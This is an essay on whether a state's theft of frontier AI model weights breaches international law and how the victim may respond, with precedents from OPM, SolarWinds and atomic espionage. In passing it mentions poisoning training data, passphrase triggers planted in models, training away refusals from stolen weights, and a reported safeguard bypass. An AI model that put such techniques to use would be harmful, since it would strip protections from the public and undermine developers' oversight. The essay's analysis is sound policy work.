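Masahiro Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, argued in July 2026 that American and British policy on AI has moved ahead of the two countries' legal positions. Both have kept a high threshold for what counts as a breach of international law, which protects the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, when they enter foreign networks without damaging them. Both now also regard AI infrastructure as a strategic asset, and the United States placed export controls on the weights of advanced models before rescinding the rule in May 2025. If another state copied such weights, neither government would have a clear basis for calling the theft unlawful under international law. Each could impose sanctions and indict the hackers under its own domestic law, but the allies would lack the shared legal finding that a stronger collective response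 would need.

Kurosaki argues that Washington can no longer put off deciding whether to adopt the strict view, but he does not tell it to do so. The gap he describes is real. In 2015 intruders copied the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and a former head of the CIA and NSA called it "honorable espionage work". It would be hard to be as lenient toward State B, but American legal positions have not changed to reflect that.

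The gap also benefits the victim. If harmless intrusion does not breach international law, State A may break into State B's servers to find out where the weights went. A government that adopts the strict view would need a legal justification even for that.

The strict view also fails to cover some data poisoning. Kurosaki recommends it partly because it identifies the breach at the moment of intrusion, before poisoned training data has done any visible harm. He cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets used to train major models for as little as $60. But much of that data comes from the open web. State B could put corrupted text on its own websites and wait for the developer to collect it. It would never enter State A's computers, so there would be no intrusion to treat as a breach.

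Kurosaki's larger claim is that customary law is moving toward the strict view. Custom requires both consistent practice by states and their belief that the law requires it, but consistent practice is hard to show because states continue to spy. He relies on the *Nicaragua* judgment to argue that a breach weakens a rule only if the offender claims a right to act that way, not if it denies the conduct. China denied the personnel-records theft and Russia denied the SolarWinds campaign, so on this reasoning neither operation weakened the rule.

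This reply assumes that a rule already existed. States deny spying whether or not it is lawful, because admitting it would expose sources and embarrass the government, so denial is weak evidence of what a state thinks the law is. The United States has also openly defended the lawfulness of espionage, which the *Nicaragua* test treats as damaging to a rule. The Defense Department's general counsel said in 2020 that international law does not prohibit espionage in itself, even when it involves "virtual intrusion into foreign territory", and the department's Law of War Manual takes much the same line. The United States has been fairly consistent when it is the victim. *Not Illegal*, an article on the SolarWinds campaign, points out that Washington denounced and sanctioned Russia without calling the operation a violation of international law.

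Kurosaki's evidence from AI policy has a similar weakness. He reads the export controls and other measures as implicit claims that stealing weights is wrongful, but states have always protected their secrets by law while accepting that others would try to steal them. Terry counts China and Russia as supporters of the strict view because they rejected a cybercrime treaty that lets foreign authorities reach some data without the host state's consent. But a government can refuse foreign police a standing right of access and still consider spying permissible.

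More governments are now willing to state the strict view in public, and the African Union speaks for 55 of them. That makes it harder to describe the effects view as settled law. The strict view is not yet settled either, because the states that do most of the spying continue to do it and at least one of them defends the practice.

### What State A may lawfully do

State A may always respond with retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful. It can expel diplomats, close a consulate, or impose sanctions that break no treaty. It doesn't have to prove that State B broke international law, which is one reason governments rely on these measures after espionage. It can also prosecute the individual hackers under its own criminal law.

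Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as disabling a server in State B, but are allowed in response to a prior breach. They must stay below the use of force, be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, be reversible. State A must normally call on State B to stop and give notice first, unless urgency or the need for surprise rules that out. Countermeasures must aim to end the breach or obtain reparation, not to punish. Schmitt adds that a countermeasure with no prospect of success is retaliation.

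These conditions make Kurosaki's gap matter less in practice in variant 1. Once the download has finished, State A would want every copy deleted, but it could never verify that they had been. Countermeasures are more useful in variant 2, where State A could press State B to give up the dormant access, but State A needs the strict view to show a breach there. In variant 3, State A has a good claim on either view, at least if the weights are permanently lost. Even the African Union's position would leave State A unsure when it could lawfully use countermeasures, because the Union reserved its opinion on that question.

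State A would also have to be right about the culprit. The burden of proof is on the state that takes countermeasures, and international courts tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence", according to the CCDCOE's *Economic cyber espionage*. Traffic from State B's government servers is usually not enough, since someone else may have hijacked them. If State A is wrong, its countermeasures are themselves unlawful. Allies may not be able to help. Estonia has argued that uninjured states can take countermeasures too, with some support from New Zealand, but France rejects this and Canada sees too little state practice to support it.

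A state can plead necessity even if no other state has breached international law first. The plea excuses an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. For example, State A's engineers might catch the theft while the weights are passing through a rented server in a third country. Because the transfer takes hours, State A might have time to knock the server offline but not to get that country's help. The plea could succeed if the model were dangerous enough for its loss to be a grave peril. It would probably fail if the developer could disconnect its own network, because disabling the foreign server would not be the only way to stop the theft.

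Self-defence, the only response here that allows State A to use force, requires an armed attack. The United States applies a lower threshold than most states, holding that any unlawful use of force is an armed attack. This view would matter if State B used its dormant access or its altered model to cause deaths or serious destruction. It does not help a state that has only lost exclusive possession of its weights, because copying them is not a use of force.

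## Whether weight theft should be tolerated as ordinary spying

If State B copies an unreleased model's weights and does nothing else (variant 1), it has committed espionage, but that does not oblige State A to tolerate the theft. The United States announced no sanctions over one of the largest thefts of government records in its history, but it has expelled Russian officials and indicted Chinese officers over spying that destroyed nothing. The reasons American officials gave in those cases apply only partly to weights. The stronger reasons for a firm response depend on what the stolen model can do.

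### How the United States answered earlier thefts

In 2015, intruders took background-check files from the US Office of Personnel Management that could help a foreign service turn American spies or blackmail officials. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and NSA, defended the theft as honorable and considered the records a "legitimate foreign intelligence target". The Hill's *Ex-CIA head* reports him saying that the United States should be ashamed of failing to protect the files, and that he would have taken the Chinese equivalent without asking permission. Hayden had retired and spoke only for himself, but the Obama administration never announced sanctions over the breach.

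In 2016 Hayden described the Russian theft of Democratic Party emails as "honorable state espionage" too, but he thought the Russians had crossed a line by weaponizing what they stole (The Washington Times, 2016). His test is a poor guide to weight theft because it depends on what the thief does afterwards. State A would have to tolerate the copying until State B used the model for something harmful, and by then State A could not get the weights back.

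The response to SolarWinds was harsher. In April 2021 the United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, expelled ten people from the Russian mission in Washington and sanctioned six Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services' hacking. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) lists these measures alongside others that responded to election interference, so it is unclear how much of the package was for the hack. PBS's *Biden addresses U.S. decision to expel Russian diplomats, issue sanctions* identifies the company sanctions as the first retaliation for the hack.

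A reporter asked officials why they were punishing espionage that the United States also practised. The transcript, the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), records three reasons:

- The intrusion let Russia spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems.
- An intruder can move from spying to disruption "at the blink of an eye", faster than a defender can react.
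- Private companies had to bear unusually high costs to clean up.

None of these reasons concerns the value of what the Russians read. State B broke into one developer, so the argument from scale is weak. The argument from speed fits variant 2, where the service keeps access to the training cluster, much better than it fits a theft in which the service copies the files and leaves. The developer would have to pay for a long investigation, but so would the victim of almost any serious intrusion. An official who wanted to punish variant 1 would therefore need a reason based on the weights themselves.

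More recently, American officials have used law enforcement against Chinese spying. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 the Justice Department seized the domains of a scanning platform and a proxy relay built by a contractor group. The group, which worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army, had broken into networks at Department of Energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.

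### Theft for commercial advantage

The United States has objected most consistently to spying that enriches companies. In 2014 it indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking five companies and a trade union, the first charges it had brought against known state hackers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage*, one officer stole the design specifications for pipes in a Westinghouse nuclear plant in 2010, when Westinghouse was building four such plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. Another officer did programming work for a state-owned firm, which included building a secret database of intelligence about the iron and steel industries.

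When asked how the Chinese officers' hacking differed from the NSA's work, Attorney General Eric Holder replied that "all nations are involved in intelligence gathering". eWeek's *Justice Department Charges Chinese Military Officers With Hacking* quotes him as saying that this case was different because intelligence tools were used "to gain commercial advantage". China never handed the officers over, and *Transnational State-sponsored Cyber Economic Espionage* (Rowe, 2019) calls the indictments largely symbolic. But they show that American criminal law does not follow the military's distinction between exploitation and attack. Although the case was about theft, 14 of the 31 counts alleged that the officers had sent code intending to damage computers.

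In September 2015 President Barack Obama announced that he and President Xi Jinping had reached an understanding that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" (White House, *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States*, 2015). The promise covers trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only when the thief intends to give companies or industries a competitive advantage.

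Because of the last clause, a government that hacks a company to help its own armed forces keeps the promise, even if it takes the company's most valuable secret. Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues (2020) write in *From Blurred Lines to Red Lines* that Washington framed the commitment this way so that ordinary political and military spying could continue. They report that Chinese theft fell significantly after the agreement and rose again as relations worsened. They suspect that Beijing complied as a tactical bargain and may never have accepted the American distinction between acceptable and unacceptable espionage. The G20 governments have since adopted a similar norm, and *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses*, in The Strategist, calls for governments to apply it to AI.

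The commitment is hard to apply to weights because they are both a company's product and a military asset. The pipe specifications were useful mainly to someone building that kind of power plant, but State B's service could use the stolen model to search intercepted messages and also give a copy to a domestic firm to sell to banks. The text does not specify whether commercial advantage must be the only purpose, the main one or one of several. A government could also steal the weights for its army and decide a year later to share them with industry.

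In China, commercial and military uses of AI models are already closely linked. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on models from DeepSeek, a commercial developer.

The intent would be hardest to prove in the most dangerous thefts. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer can train a model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any public service it suspects of running a stolen copy. This might catch a company, but it would not catch an intelligence agency that ran the model on a closed network.

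### What State B gains and State A loses

Kurosaki gives a reason for severity that does not depend on commercial intent. He argues that the personnel records contained information about American capability, whereas weights are the capability itself, and that "a state that loses the asset loses the capability." He is right that the thief gains the capability, since State B can use the model without learning how to build one. But except in variant 3, the victim does not lose it, because its own copy still works.

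State A does lose its lead, but how much that matters depends on the ability. If the model designs drugs, State A's patients lose nothing when State B's chemists design drugs too. If the model finds unknown flaws in software, State A's intelligence service might have used those flaws to spy on State B, which can now find and repair them. State B can also search for flaws in State A's systems. The weights also let State B's engineers search much more efficiently than outsiders could for inputs that make the model misbehave, so State A has to trust its own copy a little less. Kurosaki's claim therefore holds only for abilities that are worth more when a rival lacks them.

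The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Banerjee notes that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. If a customer gets around the safeguards on the developer's own service, the developer can close the account and fix the weakness, but it can do neither with a stolen copy.

In June 2026 the US government reacted strongly to a lesser problem than weight theft. Researchers had reportedly found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which exposed the models' ability to find software flaws and write working attacks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department then required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, even one employed by Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not separate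 foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The department withdrew the controls about three weeks later, after reassessing the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. If officials thought a bypass justified that much disruption, they could hardly regard it as routine for a foreign intelligence service to hold a copy of such a model without safeguards.

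An earlier export control, issued in January 2025, had covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that exporters needed a licence for every destination, with a presumption of approval for a group of favoured countries and of denial everywhere else. Companies never had to comply, because the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 13 May, two days before the requirements were due to take effect, that it was rescinding the rule, and promised a replacement (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

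Kurosaki treats the rule as evidence that the loss of weights is more than a trivial harm, which seems fair. But two administrations have now imposed controls on advanced models, and neither control lasted six months. That record supports the claim that some models are dangerous in foreign hands at some times, though it is too inconsistent to show that the United States regards all frontier weights as a special category.

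### How much the weights are worth

A stolen model is probably worth less than it first appears, partly because State B needs chips to run it. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by offering the model to the public, because a large American developer has more chips and lower costs. Just Security cites a 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. Limited computing capacity is a serious obstacle to commercial use but a small one to espionage or military planning, because an intelligence service with a few thousand analysts needs a tiny fraction of the computing power that a public service with millions of users does.

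Stolen weights also become outdated quickly. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, so a state in China's position might expect to match a stolen model on its own in less than a year. If models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind the frontier, as Banerjee supposes, the thief gains even less. Personnel records, by comparison, stay useful as long as the people in them work for the government.

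A few months' access to an unreleased model that speeds up AI research could be worth more to a rival than years of access to an ordinary product. Banerjee gives the hypothetical example of a model that makes its developer's researchers five times as productive. Each month, the developer would do work that used to take five months, gaining four months on a rival still working at the old pace. A rival that stole the model could stop the gap from widening if it had enough chips to use the model fully. The rival would also need computing power for experiments, which the weights don't supply.

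Weights also reveal little about how to train a successor. State B would learn the architecture but not the methods or the data, and might be unable to build the next generation. Banerjee allows for an exception if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, because State B could then ask the model about them. Banerjee also suspects that a thief who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the developer's research secrets too. State A's investigators should therefore find out what else the thief took before they value the loss.

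These points make it hard to justify treating every theft of weights as a grave event. They are a much weaker excuse for stealing a model that can find serious software flaws or speed up research, months before any rival has a comparable model.

### The freedom to spy and the cost of a harsher label

State A may also want to steal weights, because copying State B's best model and testing it would be one of the most reliable ways to learn how dangerous it was. Rowe notes that governments have long tolerated one another's national security espionage. A government that calls weight theft intolerable has to give up stealing weights itself or accept the charge of hypocrisy.

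But a state can renounce one kind of theft and keep the rest. The United States did so in 2015, when it renounced a kind it said it did not practice. A country with the leading AI developers could make a similar offer about weights and give up little, since its rivals have less worth stealing. State B would be giving up much more. China agreed to the 2015 terms under threat of sanctions and with the prospect of better relations, and Faesen and colleagues think its reasons to comply faded when relations worsened. State A would need to maintain a comparable threat or reward.

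A harsher label could also put pressure on State A to retaliate. If its president had declared that copying frontier weights was an attack, the government would have to retaliate for a theft as it would for an attack, or show that the declaration was empty. It might have to choose while still unsure who was responsible, and retaliation would not recover the weights. In 2021 American officials said repeatedly that they did not want to escalate with Russia, and President Biden said he had held back harsher measures for the sake of stability. Holding back would have been more difficult if he had already called the espionage an attack.

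This is a good argument against calling weight theft an "attack", but it only weakly supports doing nothing, because a state that can steal weights without consequences has a strong incentive to steal the next model's weights too.

### The comparison with atomic espionage

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) argues that laboratories working toward advanced general AI are "more like private nuclear facilities" than ordinary companies. The United States has lost nuclear secrets before. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, largely because of the Soviet test. A British court sentenced Fuchs to fourteen years in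 prison later that year, and the United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiracy to commit espionage in 1953.

Washington punished the spies it could reach and tried to regain its lead, but it did not treat the Soviet Union's theft of a bomb design as an armed attack. That precedent makes the theft of a model's weights a weak case for treating espionage as one.

The comparison has limits. Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which took years, while a state with a large data centre could run a stolen model almost at once. American restraint may also have come more from fear than from principle. By the time the public learned of Fuchs, the Soviet Union had the bomb, and strong retaliation would have risked a war between two nuclear powers. State A might be able to punish State B more severely without that danger. And no one involved thought that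 calling the thefts espionage excused them.

### Thefts that did not involve weights

No state appears to have been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights as of early December 2026. Two well-known cases are easy to mistake for such a theft.

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the chips and infrastructure behind Google's AI systems. Such knowledge could help a rival train many models, and it may stay useful after any one set of weights is obsolete. But Ding was an employee who copied files he already had access to, and American police could arrest him. His case is therefore little guide to how the United States would respond to a foreign intelligence service that broke in from abroad.

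The other case is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often using proxies to hide where the requests came from. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, which is a weaker charge than directing it.

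Distillation lets a copier imitate a model's behaviour by asking it questions, without taking its weights. Whether the outputs count as trade secrets is a novel legal question, according to Just Security. While the copying is under way, the developer can also make the resulting data less useful by subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, as the agencies recommend. This defence would not work against State B, which has the whole model and can question it without limit. State B also could not have distilled the model from outside, because the developer had not released it.

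No theft has been confirmed, but this is only mildly reassuring because a victim may not notice a theft. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on RAND's scale for protecting weights. A developer at that level can keep out criminals but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

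American officials do not appear to have announced how they would respond to such a theft either. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier models were transforming hacking. Kurosaki points out that the partners said nothing about the legal basis for responding if another state targeted AI infrastructure.

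State A could be more specific without calling the theft an attack. It could announce that it will expel officials of any government caught copying an unreleased model's weights, and sanction any company that runs the stolen model, whatever the thief's original purpose. State A would then not have to prove commercial intent, and it could still respond more strongly if State B used the model to cause harm.
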